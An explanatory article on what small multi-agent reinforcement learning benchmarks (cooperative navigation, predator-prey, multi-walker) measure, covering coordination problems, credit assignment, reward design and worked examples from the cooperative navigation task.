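# Cooperative navigation, predator-prey and multi-walker: what small multi-agent benchmarks measure

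## Learning agents, shared rewards and the origin of the three tasks

Cooperative navigation, predator-prey and multi-walker are small computer simulations in which learning agents, usually two to ten of them, have to act together to earn reward. In cooperative navigation, discs on a flat surface spread out over a set of landmarks. In predator-prey, slow discs chase a faster one. In multi-walker, two-legged robots carry a long package on top of them. All three tasks took their present form in research papers from 2017. They have since become standard tests in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers often take a good score as a sign that an algorithm can produce coordinated behaviour.

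### Learning with one agent

A reinforcement learning agent learns from the consequences of its own actions. At each time step it receives an observation, a list of numbers such as the distances to nearby objects, and picks an action, such as a push to the left. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that is high when the outcome suits the task. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting position until a step limit or a final event such as a fall. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and it is the usual score. Most algorithms internally use a discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which a factor γ slightly below 1 gives later rewards less weight. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of its full value.

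The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In these tasks the policy is usually a neural network, which starts with random weights and so behaves aimlessly at first. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the expected return. Policy gradient methods do this directly, by making actions more probable after they have led to a high return. Q-learning instead trains a network to predict the return from each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. Actor-critic methods combine both ideas by training a policy, called the actor, and a second network, called the critic, whose predictions of return guide the changes to the actor.

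Even a single agent has trouble working out which of its actions led to a reward. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) give the example of chess in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, a survey of how researchers build such systems. In chess, the reward comes only at the end, and the last move is rarely the whole reason for the win. Training also depends on chance, through the initial weights, the starting positions and the actions the agent happens to try. A seed is the number that fixes these random draws. Two runs of the same code with different seeds can produce different policies, so researchers normally train with several seeds and report an average.

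### What changes with several agents

When two agents learn in the same environment, the outcome of each one's action depends on what the other does at the same moment. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with rock-paper-scissors. If agent A always plays rock, agent B's best choice is paper. But A is learning too, and once it moves away from rock, paper is no longer the best choice. The rules haven't changed, but the environment now behaves differently from B's point of view, a problem called non-stationarity.

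Much of deep reinforcement learning relies on a replay buffer, a store of past experience that the algorithm reuses. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) pointed out that this experience goes stale when teammates change their policies, because the same action in the same state no longer leads to the same result. Policy gradient methods suffer from noise instead. In a toy game where N agents each choose at random between two actions and earn a reward only if all of them pick the right one, the chance that a single try will push the policies in the right direction falls as 0.5 to the power N. With ten agents, it is about one in a thousand.

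Each agent also sees only part of the state. A robot in multi-walker senses the ground, the package and its immediate neighbours, but not robots further down the line. No agent sees a teammate's choice before making its own.

A shared reward, which every member of the team receives no matter who earned it, also makes it hard to tell which agent's actions helped. In another example from Maisonhaute and colleagues, two agents collect resources for a common score. Agent A sees a resource and walks away from it just as agent B picks one up elsewhere. The team's reward is positive, so A's learning algorithm makes walking away more likely. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as the team grows because each agent's contribution is a smaller part of the total.

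### Two formal models

The standard model of a team with a shared reward and partial views is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2017) write it as a tuple (I, S, {Aᵢ}, {Zᵢ}, T, R, O). I is the set of agents, S is the set of states, Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i, and Zᵢ is the set of observations it can receive. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the actions of all agents. O gives the probability of the observations the agents then receive, and R is the single reward the whole team shares. A solution gives each agent a policy that uses only that agent's observations, and the aim is to find the set of policies with the highest expected return. Computing that set exactly is intractable, which is one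 reason researchers turn to learning.

A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, gives each agent i its own reward function rᵢ, and each agent tries to maximise its own return. If all the reward functions are identical, the game is a team problem again. If they differ, the agents may be rivals, or partly rivals and partly allies. Lowe and colleagues use the partially observable version. Cooperative navigation and multi-walker fit the Dec-POMDP if every agent receives the same reward. Predator-prey needs the more general Markov game because the prey loses when the predators gain.

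Designers of a team task can also use local rewards, which go only to the agent whose action caused them. This makes credit assignment easier, and Gupta and colleagues found that local rewards sped up learning, though they still judged the finished policies by the joint reward. But Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) note in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that learns from its own performance may drift away from the team's goal.

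### Ways to train a team

The simplest method is independent learning, which trains each agent on its own experience and treats its teammates as part of the environment. It can use any single-agent algorithm, but it does not correct for non-stationarity. IPPO is the independent version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a single-agent actor-critic algorithm. PPO makes an action more probable when its outcome was better than the critic predicted, and it limits how much each update changes the policy. IPPO trains each agent this way, using a critic that receives only that agent's observations.

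Training usually happens in simulation, where the program has access to everything. Centralised training with decentralised execution takes advantage of this by letting the learning algorithm use the observations and actions of all agents, as long as each finished policy uses only its own agent's observations. In an actor-critic method, the critic can receive the extra information because it is not used after training.

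MADDPG, Lowe and colleagues' algorithm, does this for DDPG, a single-agent method whose actor outputs one definite action and whose critic indicates how a small change to that action would alter the return. In MADDPG each agent has its own critic, Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N), where x can hold the observations of all agents and a₁ to a_N are their actions. Once the critic has every action as input, the next state no longer depends on which policies produced those actions, so the environment is stationary again for the critic. Because each agent has its own critic, agents can also have different rewards, so the method works for rivals as well as teammates.

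MAPPO adds a centralised critic to PPO. The critic usually estimates the return from the state of the whole team, without the agents' current actions as input. The policies learn through the same limited updates as in IPPO, so comparing the two methods largely tests what the centralised critic contributes.

Researchers combine parameter sharing with any of these methods. All agents use one neural network as their policy, and it is trained on every agent's experience. The agents can still behave differently because each feeds its own observations into the network. Gupta and colleagues also gave the network each agent's index number. Parameter sharing suits agents with the same body and abilities.

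Papers in this area use "centralized" and "decentralized" inconsistently. Gupta and colleagues call parameter sharing "decentralized" because each agent acts on its own, while Gross and colleagues call a shared network "centralized" because the agents learn together. A reader comparing results across papers has to check what the agents shared.

### The three tasks

In cooperative navigation, the agents are discs that move on a plane with landmarks, usually three of each. They observe the relative positions of the landmarks and of each other. The team's reward is higher when each landmark has an agent close to it, and agents lose reward when they collide. No agent is assigned a landmark, so the agents have to divide the landmarks among themselves. If two head for the same landmark, another is left uncovered. The task is named simple_spread in the software.

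Predator-prey, or simple_tag, takes place in the same kind of flat world, with large obstacles. Several predators, commonly three, chase one faster prey. Each time a predator touches the prey, the predators gain reward and the prey loses some. The prey can also be a learning agent, in which case the predators' score depends on how well the prey has learned to flee. Since the prey is faster, the obvious plan for the predators is to close in from several sides.

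Multi-walker has more demanding physics than the other two tasks. Two-legged robots stand in a row on uneven ground, under a package that stretches across all of them and is too large for one robot to move. Each robot controls its own leg joints. The team earns reward for carrying the package forward and takes a heavy penalty if the package touches the ground, which also ends the episode. The discs in the other two tasks are easy to move, but a walker must learn to stay upright and take steps before it can cooperate. A poor score can therefore come from bad walking as easily as from bad coordination.

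### Where the tasks came from

Pursuit is the oldest of these ideas. In 2017, Gupta and colleagues called it a standard task for testing multi-agent algorithms and cited work on pursuit-evasion games from 2002. In their version, pursuers move on a grid and catch randomly moving evaders by blocking them on four sides. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which four predators with partial views had to coordinate to catch one prey.

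Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) originally built the particle world behind cooperative navigation and today's predator-prey to test whether agents would develop a simple language to reach their goals. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, the agents came to use streams of abstract symbols with a vocabulary and a syntax. When the researchers removed that channel, the agents resorted to pointing and guiding.

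Lowe and colleagues, including Mordatch and Abbeel, turned this world into a set of test tasks. They dropped the assumption that all agents have the same actions and observations, and they added rivals. The set included cooperative navigation, predator-prey, and games about communication, deception and secret messages. The advantage of their new algorithm, MADDPG, was less pronounced in cooperative navigation and predator-prey than in some of the other tasks. In a game where a speaker must direct a listener to a landmark, DDPG failed to learn the right behaviour, while listeners trained with MADDPG reached the target 84 per cent of the time. In predator-prey, MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey 10.3 times.

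Gupta and colleagues at Stanford University created multi-walker in the same year. They wanted to know whether deep reinforcement learning could handle teams with continuous actions and no explicit communication. They put several robots into BipedalWalker, an existing single-robot task, and laid the package across them. The other tasks in their set were pursuit and collecting moving food targets.

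OpenAI, where several of the MADDPG researchers worked, published the code of the particle world as the *Multi-Agent Particle Environment*. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates the repository to August 2017 and had counted 803 forks (copies by other developers) by April 2025. OpenAI no longer updates the code, and its notes refer users to PettingZoo, a library that gives many multi-agent tasks a common programming interface. Terry, Black and colleagues (2020), in *PettingZoo*, took over both the particle tasks and the Stanford set. They described the inherited code as popular but unmaintained, and wrote that it had needed a great deal of work to run at all.

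The particle tasks have since moved again, this time to a separate package called MPE2, according to *MPE (moved to MPE2)*, a notice from the Farama Foundation, which hosts PettingZoo. MPE2 keeps the tasks' names and adds a few new tasks. The maintainers also made several minor fixes, some of which affect the actions, observations and rewards.

New research still uses all three tasks. In *MAGIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a method that rewards agents for helpful effects on their teammates in cooperative navigation and predator-prey. They used MADDPG as the base algorithm and measured success by team return over five seeds. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026) used multi-walker to study agents whose information or actions arrive late. It trained two walkers with PPO for up to 20 million time steps under delayed observations, then tested the same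 policies with delayed actions.

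## What makes a task a test of coordination

A high team return is evidence of coordination only if the agents could not have achieved it while ignoring one another. Two robots that sweep separate rooms may share a reward and a deadline, but each can sweep its room without any information about the other.

A coordination problem exists when the best action for one agent depends on what the others choose. In the clearest cases, the team has two or more good joint plans, and parts of different plans combine into a bad one. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor get past each other if both step to their own left or both step to their own right, but they collide if one steps left and the other right.

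In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) use incompatible equilibria to define precisely when agents need to coordinate. An equilibrium is a joint plan from which no agent can gain by changing only its own part. Two equilibria are incompatible if the return falls when one agent follows its part of the second plan while the rest keep to the first. Their example is the penalty game, in which two agents each choose a, b or c. Both receive 10 if they both choose a or both choose c, 2 if they both choose b, and k if one chooses a and the other c. Every other pair of choices gives 0. If k is 0, the agents have to agree on a or on c. If k is 10, they don't need to agree, because every combination of a and c gives the same return. If k is above 10, the best plans have one agent choose a and the other c.

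The coordination demand of a task is the return a team loses when each agent chooses without regard to what its teammates will do. For a one-step game, let J* be the reward for the best joint action. Let J₀ be the average reward when every agent picks the action that does best against partners who choose at random, with ties broken at random. The demand is J* − J₀. In the penalty game, the demand is zero when k = 10. When k = 0, each agent picks a or c at random, they match half the time, and the demand is 10 − 5 = 5. Assuming random partners is only one way to define "without regard", and another definition would give a different number. This assumption works poorly in long tasks, because a walker that moves its legs at random falls over.

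### Cooperation, timing, communication and credit

Whether a game is cooperative depends on the agents' interests. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, call a game cooperative when all players receive the same reward from their joint action. Fulda and Ventura, in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, let the rewards differ as long as any joint action that is best for one agent is best for all. The penalty game meets both definitions at every value of k, including the value at which it poses no coordination problem. Agents whose interests partly conflict can also face a coordination problem. For example, two drivers at a crossroads would each rather go first, but both lose if neither gives way.

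Needing to coordinate is also different from acting at the same time. The sweeping robots act at the same time but have no need to coordinate, while a relay runner must fit the handover to a teammate who started earlier. Simultaneous choice does make coordination harder, because no one can see what the others do before choosing. If one person in the corridor visibly steps aside first, the other faces an ordinary single-agent decision.

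Agents can solve a coordination problem by communicating or by following a rule fixed in advance, such as driving on the right. They can also learn to match each other through repeated play, without exchanging messages.

Credit assignment is a difficulty in learning, and a coordination problem can remain after it is solved. If both agents know the full payoff table of the penalty game with k at 0, they don't need to learn what each action earns, but they still have to settle on the same action, a or c.

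### Two equally good conventions

Claus and Boutilier (1998) studied the simplest version of this problem in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. Both agents receive the reward in the table.

| | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks A | 10 | 0 |
| Agent 1 picks B | 0 | 10 |

Against a random partner, A and B each give an average reward of 5. Agents that explored purely at random would therefore never learn to prefer either. In the experiment, the agents increasingly favoured whichever action had given the higher average reward so far. A few lucky matches on A make agent 1 choose A more often, which raises the average reward agent 2 gets from A. Independent learners coordinated quickly this way, and over 100 trials they settled on each convention about half the time. Learners that could also see their partner's actions did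 only somewhat better.

The payoffs are the same for A and B, so the convention a pair learns depends on chance during training. Two pairs trained separately can both earn 10 in every round. But if an agent from one pair plays with an agent from the other, they share a convention only half the time, so their expected reward is 5, the same as if each chose at random.

### The climbing game and relative overgeneralisation

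Claus and Boutilier's climbing game has a single best joint action, worth 11. It is still much harder to learn.

| | Agent 2 picks a | Agent 2 picks b | Agent 2 picks c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 picks b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 picks c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Early in training, each agent acts almost at random. Agent 1's average reward is (11 − 30 + 0)/3 ≈ −6.3 from action a, (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 ≈ −5.7 from b, and (0 + 0 + 5)/3 ≈ 1.7 from c. Agent 2's averages, calculated down the columns, are about −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both agents learn to prefer c, and together they earn 5. By the formula above, the coordination demand is 6.

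The pair moves on from a reward of 5. While agent 2 keeps to c, agent 1 learns that b gives 6. Agent 2 can then raise the reward to 7 by choosing b as well. Each of these steps needs only one agent to change. To get from 7 to 11, both must change at once, and if only one tries a, the reward is −30. If a partner chooses only between a and b, a is the best reply only when the partner picks a more than 73 per cent of the time (30/41). In the 1998 experiment, the agents remained at 7.

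Researchers call this trap relative overgeneralisation, a term Wei and Luke trace to Wiegand (2004). It occurs when learners prefer a worse equilibrium to the best one because each agent's part in the worse equilibrium does better against arbitrary actions by its partners. Wei and Luke note that it can arise only if each agent has at least three actions. An example from *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows why. Two agents gain 3 if both take a risky action, lose 6 if only one does, and get nothing if both play safe. If p is the chance that the partner takes the risk, the risky action is worth 3p − 6(1 − p) and a safe one −6p, so the risk pays when p is above 2/5. With one safe action, a random partner takes the risk half the time, so the agents learn to take it too. With two safe actions, p falls to 1/3, which is below the threshold.

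How often learners fall into the trap depends on how they judge an action. Matignon and colleagues ran 500 trials of several algorithms with carefully tuned exploration. Independent Q-learners found a best joint action in every trial of the penalty game with k at 0, where the only difficulty is choosing a convention. In the climbing game, they found the best joint action in 16 per cent of trials. Optimistic learners, which judge each action by the best reward it has brought, succeeded every time. Their success rate fell to 7 per cent when the reward for both agents choosing b varied randomly around 7, because they mistook unusually high rewards for the true value. Optimism also doesn't help agents choose between two conventions, since the best reward seen is 10 for both. The optimistic algorithm in these trials therefore had an extra rule that made each agent keep its current choice until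 it found a better one.

The newer methods used on discs and walkers have the same weakness. Shi and Liu (2022), in *CURO*, found it in deep learning algorithms based on Q-learning and on policy gradients. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) derives it for policy gradient methods in games with continuous actions, where small local improvements can lead the policy to a suboptimal solution. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), a standard learner converged to a lower reward in the climbing game, while a version of MAPPO with optimistic updates reached the best joint action.

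### Rewards that create coordination demand

A designer can build coordination problems into a task through the reward alone, so how much the agents depend on each other can be chosen largely separately from how their bodies move. *MESA* (2024) put climbing-game payoffs into a particle-world task with landmarks and into a simulated swimmer whose two joint angles served as the two agents' choices.

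A common device is to count each target only once in the team's total. Suppose two agents choose between two targets worth 1 each. They earn 2 if they split up and 1 if they go to the same target. This is the two-convention game with one agent's labels reversed, and its coordination demand is half a point. Cooperative navigation uses this kind of reward.

A task can also require coordination by rewarding agents only when several of them act together. Gupta and colleagues gave their pursuers a reward of 5 for surrounding an evader, and in their food-collecting task at least 8 of the 16 agents had to join in to earn a reward of 10. Group size alone does not determine how much coordination such a reward requires. If there is only one target and a failed attempt carries no penalty, going there is never worse than staying away. Going is then what Fulda and Ventura call a dominant strategy, a choice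 that is best whatever the others do, so each agent can ignore its teammates. With two targets, the agents have to pick the same one, as in the two-convention game.

In other tasks, one agent's failure ends the episode for the whole team. Gupta and colleagues' walkers earned 1 for moving the package forward and lost 100 for dropping it. A rule like this penalises the whole team for any agent's mistake, but it demands more coordination only where the right move depends on what teammates do, such as a pace that is safe if the neighbours match it. It also makes exploration risky. If each of n agents tries a random action with probability ε, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, as Matignon and colleagues point out. At an ε of 10 per cent, that is 27 per cent of steps for three agents and 65 per cent for ten.

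The climbing game relies on a penalty for acting alone, which can be just a missed reward. In an n-agent version from *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the team earns n if every agent chooses the first of three actions, n/2 if none does, and nothing otherwise. When an agent's partners choose at random, either of the other two actions is safer and has an expected reward 2ⁿ⁻² times that of the first. The expected rewards are equal with two agents, but with six, a safe action's is 16 times as high, even though it can earn the team at most half as much.

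#### Shared or local, dense or sparse

When all agents share one reward, the best joint plan is always an equilibrium, because no agent can gain by leaving it. Local rewards remove that guarantee. Suppose two agents choose between targets worth 3 and 1, and agents at the same target split its value. The team does best with one agent at each target, for a total of 4. But if each agent receives only its own share, both go to the larger target, since half of 3 is more than 1, and the total is 3. Local penalties can also make coordination harder in the game with the risky action. The 2/5 threshold holds when both agents bear the loss of 6. If only the agent that took the risk bore the loss, its partner would have to join in more than 2/3 of the time for the risk to be worth taking.

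These effects counteract the faster learning that local rewards can bring. If researchers train agents on a local reward but score them on a shared one, a low score may mean that the agents competently pursued the local reward instead.

A sparse reward arrives only when the team succeeds, while a dense one changes at nearly every step. Gupta and colleagues added 0.01 whenever an agent merely encountered an evader or a piece of food. A bonus that small makes the main reward easier to find and hardly affects which joint plan is best, but a larger one can change the problem. Shi and Liu deliberately adjust the reward to create easier versions of a task, train agents on those, and transfer what the agents learn to the original. Two tasks with the same name and physics can therefore require different amounts of coordination. A team may also fail under a sparse reward simply because it never came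 across the reward.

### Four checks

Researchers cannot write out the payoff table of a task with continuous positions and hundreds of steps, so they have to infer by comparison how much coordination it requires.

The easiest comparison is with a hand-written rule that ignores teammates. In Gupta and colleagues' pursuit task, such a rule sent each pursuer towards the nearest evader in range and otherwise moved it at random. If the rule scores as well as a trained team, that team's score is no evidence of coordination. If it scores worse, the reason may be that it gets stuck on obstacles, so the gap shows a need for coordination only if the rule is otherwise a good one. A rule that ignores teammates during play can also contain coordination that the programmer did beforehand. In the two-convention game, "always pick A" earns the full 10 because the programmer gave both agents the same rule.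 A rule that sends agent 1 to the left-hand target and agent 2 to the right is also coordinated in advance.

Comparison with independent learning is common because most papers already run an independent algorithm. If a method with centralised training wins, its extra information helped, but perhaps only by making the training signal less noisy. A tie is even harder to interpret, because independent learners can succeed at a task that requires coordination, as they did in the two-convention game. A tie can also mean that both methods failed. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that in a climbing game, a critic that takes both agents' actions as input gives the same expected policy gradient as an independent one. The centralised critic can assign a high value to the best joint action, but each agent's policy is still updated using an average over its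 partner's current behaviour.

Swapping partners between training runs tests whether a score depends on a convention that agents learned in only one run. If every team did well with its own members, a sharp fall after the swap is strong evidence that the agents relied on each other's habits. Wei and Luke cite experiments from 2006 in which learners that easily reached the best equilibrium with copies of themselves struggled with partners trained by other algorithms. If the score does not fall, that is weaker evidence that the task requires little coordination. For example, two pairs that have both learned to earn 11 in the climbing game can swap members without lowering their scores, because both have learned the only best solution, yet that game requires more coordination than the two-convention game.

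Researchers can also remove information about teammates, such as their positions, from what each agent observes. If they remove it from a policy that is already trained, the score may drop only because the input is unlike its training data, so they need to train a new team without the information. If the new team scores lower than the original, the information was useful, though possibly only for avoiding collisions. If it scores just as well, the agents don't need to observe their teammates, but they may still coordinate through fixed roles they learned together.

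Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, measure such dependence without removing anything. They use mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. One measure is how much an agent's private observations and history help to predict a teammate's action, beyond what the teammate itself has seen. Others measure the link between two agents' actions at the same step, and the influence of one agent's past on another's present choice. Across 37 scenarios, they found that coordination was common but took very different forms. A positive value is good evidence that the agents' behaviour is linked, but a value of zero is not evidence against a link. In the two-convention game, a pair that has settled on A gives zero on all three measures because each agent picks A every time, which leaves no uncertainty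 to reduce. Yet their reward of 10 depends entirely on their choices matching.

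## Cooperative navigation and the division of targets

In cooperative navigation, agents, represented as discs, choose between targets in continuous space. The team has 25 time steps, and each agent must end up at a different landmark. The rules below come from the source code of *Simple Spread*, the Farama Foundation's PettingZoo version of the task, and the physics comes from OpenAI's original code.

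### Rules

At the start of an episode, the program places N agents and N landmarks, by default three of each, at random in a square without walls that runs from −1 to 1 on both axes. It draws each position independently, so two landmarks can lie very close together. Agents are discs with a radius of 0.15. They can pass over landmarks but not through each other, because a contact force pushes overlapping agents apart.

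At each step an agent does nothing or pushes left, right, down or up. In the continuous version it outputs five numbers between 0 and 1, so it can push gently or diagonally. OpenAI's code declares five discrete actions but also accepts fractions of them, so an agent can combine several pushes. However, Farama Foundation's *MPE*, a general guide to the suite, lists continuous actions as OpenAI's default and discrete actions as the current one.

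A push changes an agent's velocity, which then changes its position. At each step in OpenAI's code, an agent loses a quarter of its speed, gains 0.5 from a full push, and moves by a tenth of the resulting speed. Starting from rest, it moves 0.05 in the first step and needs 13 steps of constant pushing to cross the square. Its top speed is 2, or 0.2 per step, and if it stops pushing at that speed, it drifts another 0.6. An agent therefore has to learn to brake, as it would even without teammates.

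With three agents, each observation is a list of 18 numbers. The first 14 give the agent's own velocity and position, the relative positions of the three landmarks, and the relative positions of the two teammates. The last four are reserved for messages and are always zero because agents in this task are silent. The observation omits teammates' velocities, so an agent without memory has to guess where they are heading. All agents receive the landmarks in the same order, so they could use that order to divide the targets, with agent 1 going to landmark 1 and so on.

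Researchers often alter these rules. *Hierarchical Lead Critic based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds teammates' velocities to the observations. *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes teammates' positions to make the task harder. Agents then can't tell who is closer to a landmark, so they have to rely more on roles fixed during training.

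### The reward formula

The reward has a shared part and a local part. Write d(i, l) for the distance between the centre of agent i and landmark l. The shared part is

G = −Σₗ minᵢ d(i, l).

For each landmark, the program finds the distance to the closest agent, then adds up these distances and makes the total negative. The local part Lᵢ is minus the number of teammates that agent i overlaps, meaning teammates whose centres are less than 0.3 away. The agent's reward at that step is

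rᵢ = (1 − ρ)G + ρLᵢ,

where ρ is a setting called local_ratio, with a default of 0.5. Both parts are zero or negative, so zero is the highest possible reward. The program checks for overlaps at every step, and two discs that lean on each other for five steps lose five points each before weighting. The "number of collisions" is thus closer to a measure of time spent in contact.

In 2017, all agents shared the collision penalty. Maisonhaute and colleagues point out that Lowe and colleagues' paper is unclear about this, but the released code confirms it. OpenAI's program calculates a reward for each agent from the full shared part and that agent's collisions, then gives every agent the sum of these rewards. In the current version, only the two agents that collide are penalised. The agents' rewards can therefore differ, so with default settings the task no longer strictly fits the Dec-POMDP,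 in which the whole team receives one reward.

Changing local_ratio does not restore the old arrangement. At 0, all agents receive the same reward, but it includes no collision penalty. At 1, the reward doesn't depend on the landmarks, and agents can earn the maximum by avoiding collisions. Researchers who want a shared collision penalty have to add up the agents' rewards themselves, as *From Solo to Symphony* (2025) does.

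Summing the agents' rewards also changes how heavily collisions are penalised relative to distance. With ρ at 0.5, one step of contact lowers an agent's own reward as much as one unit of total distance. The sum over three agents includes the distance term three times but the contact penalty only twice, once for each agent involved, so a step of contact counts as much as two thirds of a unit of distance. An agent trained on its own reward will therefore be slightly more cautious than the summed score warrants, for example when it could reach an open landmark sooner by brushing past a teammate. This affects comparisons between algorithms. In *Hierarchical Lead Critic based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, centralised critics learn from the sum while local critics learn from the default reward, so the methods it compares optimise slightly different objectives.

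### A worked example

Suppose the left, right and top landmarks are at (−0.5, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.8). The table gives the starting positions of agents A, B and C and each agent's distance to each landmark.

| | Left landmark | Right landmark | Top landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at (−0.6, −0.3) | 0.32 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| B at (−0.3, −0.3) | 0.36 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| C at (0, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

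The closest agents are 0.32, 0.71 and 0.30 away from the three landmarks, so the shared part starts at −1.32. A and B are exactly 0.3 apart, which does not count as an overlap. Each agent's reward is half of the shared part, or −0.66.

Now suppose each agent goes to its nearest landmark. A and B both choose the left one and C takes the top one. No one goes to the right landmark, and the closest agent to it is C, 0.94 away. If A and B both stood exactly on the left landmark, the shared part would be −0.94 and the rewards would be:

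- A and B: 0.5 × (−0.94) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.97 each
- C: 0.5 × (−0.94) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.47

In the simulation, the contact force would keep the centres of A and B apart, which changes these values by a few hundredths. If B goes to the right landmark instead, all three distances fall to zero, no agents collide, and every agent receives 0. Over the last 15 steps of an episode, the difference between the two outcomes adds up to 14.6 points each for A and B and 7.1 for C.

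C loses reward although it made the right choice, because the shared part of the reward depends on the whole team. OpenAI's original rule would also penalize C for the collision between A and B. Every agent would receive 3 × (−0.94) − 2 = −4.83, ignoring an error in how OpenAI's code counts collisions.

The layout in this example is typical. Any three landmarks divide the square into three regions, according to which landmark is closest. If the regions take up shares p₁, p₂ and p₃ of the square, the chance that three randomly placed agents start in three different regions is 6p₁p₂p₃. This chance is highest when the regions are equal, at 6/27, or 22 per cent. In at least 78 per cent of episodes, then, two or more agents start with the same nearest landmark. If each agent went to its nearest landmark and stayed there, at least one other landmark would be left uncovered.

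### N! ways to divide the landmarks

The shared part of the reward depends on whether an agent is at each landmark, regardless of which one. N agents can divide N landmarks in N! ways, which is 6 for three agents and 720 for six. Once the agents have arrived, all of these divisions earn the same reward, and no agent can gain by leaving its place. The divisions are also incompatible in Matignon and colleagues' sense, because if one agent follows a different division from the others, two agents end up at one landmark and another landmark stays empty. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn a series of tasks, uses cooperative navigation because agents have to divide the landmarks without communicating.

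The divisions are equally good only once the agents have reached their landmarks, however. While agents are still travelling, their landmarks are uncovered and the team loses reward at every step. In the example, the best division sends A left, B right and C to the top, for a total distance of 1.47. The worst sends A right, B to the top and C left, for a total of 2.99. The starting positions therefore usually make one division better than the rest, and agents that can all see these positions can in principle each work out that division independently.

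When the positions do not favour any division, the agents still need a convention for choosing one. With two landmarks at (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0) and two agents at (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), every agent is 0.71 from every landmark, so both divisions take equally long. The agents need a rule such as "the upper one goes left". Even agents that share one neural network can learn that rule, since each observes its own position. Near-ties are more common than exact ties, and in a near-tie the agents do much worse by choosing different divisions than by both choosing the slightly longer one.

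### An agent without a signal

The shared part depends only on the agent closest to each landmark. At the start of the example, A is closest to the left landmark, C is closest to the other two, and B is closest to none. Whichever way B pushes first, it moves by 0.05, and if its teammates stay where they are, the shared part remains at −1.32. If B keeps pushing right, it takes three steps to get closer to the right landmark than C is, and the shared part improves only then.

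In practice the teammates move too. If A pushes up and C pushes right on the first step, the total distance falls by 0.08 whatever B does. An independent learning algorithm attributes that improvement to B's action, even if B went the wrong way. MADDPG's critic receives A's and C's actions as input, so it can learn that they account for the change. This form of the credit assignment problem arises in most episodes, because at least 78 per cent of starting layouts have an agent that is closest to no landmark. That bound comes from repeating the calculation with three regions with agents and landmarks exchanged.

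C is in the opposite position, because it is closest to two landmarks at once. A first step up brings it 0.05 closer to the top landmark but 0.036 further from the right one, a net gain of 0.014. A step to the right gains 0.030. The immediate reward therefore favours moving into the gap between the two landmarks, although C is the best-placed agent to take the top one. If B never arrives, C can stop anywhere on the straight line between the two landmarks and its distances to them will add up to 0.94, so stopping halfway is worth as much as covering one of them. Lowe and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their speaker-and-listener game, where listeners that had learned to ignore the speaker moved to the middle of the landmarks.

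Agents can still learn the task, because the algorithms maximise the return over many steps. When B happens to move towards the right landmark during exploration, the later rewards are higher, and the critic can gradually learn to assign a higher value to the first steps. The collision penalty also helps, because if A and B meet at the left landmark, each loses half a point per step until one of them leaves. But if both leave, the left landmark is empty, and they face the same difficulty as the two people in the corridor.

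### When zero is out of reach

Even perfect agents cannot always reach a reward of zero. If two landmarks are less than 0.3 apart, two agents cannot stand on both without overlapping. Two random points in this square are that close 6.2 per cent of the time. Three landmarks form three pairs, and in about 17.6 per cent of layouts at least one pair is too close.

The loss is small, though. If the two landmarks are a distance d apart, one agent can stand on one of them and leave the other at distance d. Alternatively, two agents can stand just far enough apart not to overlap, which leaves a total distance of 0.3 − d. With the better option, the loss is at most 0.15, which occurs when d is 0.15. Averaged over all layouts, the unavoidable loss is about 0.01 per step. *From Solo to Symphony* places its landmarks so that they do not overlap. If this refers only to the landmarks' discs, which have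 a radius of 0.05 in OpenAI's code, the centres of two landmarks could still be as little as 0.1 apart.

The initial journey to the landmarks affects the return far more. Agents almost never start on the landmarks, so they lose reward until they arrive, and the amount depends on the layout. The highest possible return therefore varies between episodes. Researchers can tell how close a team with an average return of, say, −20 is to the best it could have done only if they also compute the best return for the same layouts.

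### The results of 2017

Lowe and colleagues compared MADDPG with independent DDPG on this task using three seeds. They trained the teams until performance levelled off and then averaged the results over 1,000 further iterations.

| | MADDPG | DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance, 3 agents | 1.767 | 1.858 |
| Collisions per episode, 3 agents | 0.209 | 0.375 |
| Average distance, 6 agents | 3.345 | 3.350 |
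| Collisions per episode, 6 agents | 1.366 | 1.585 |

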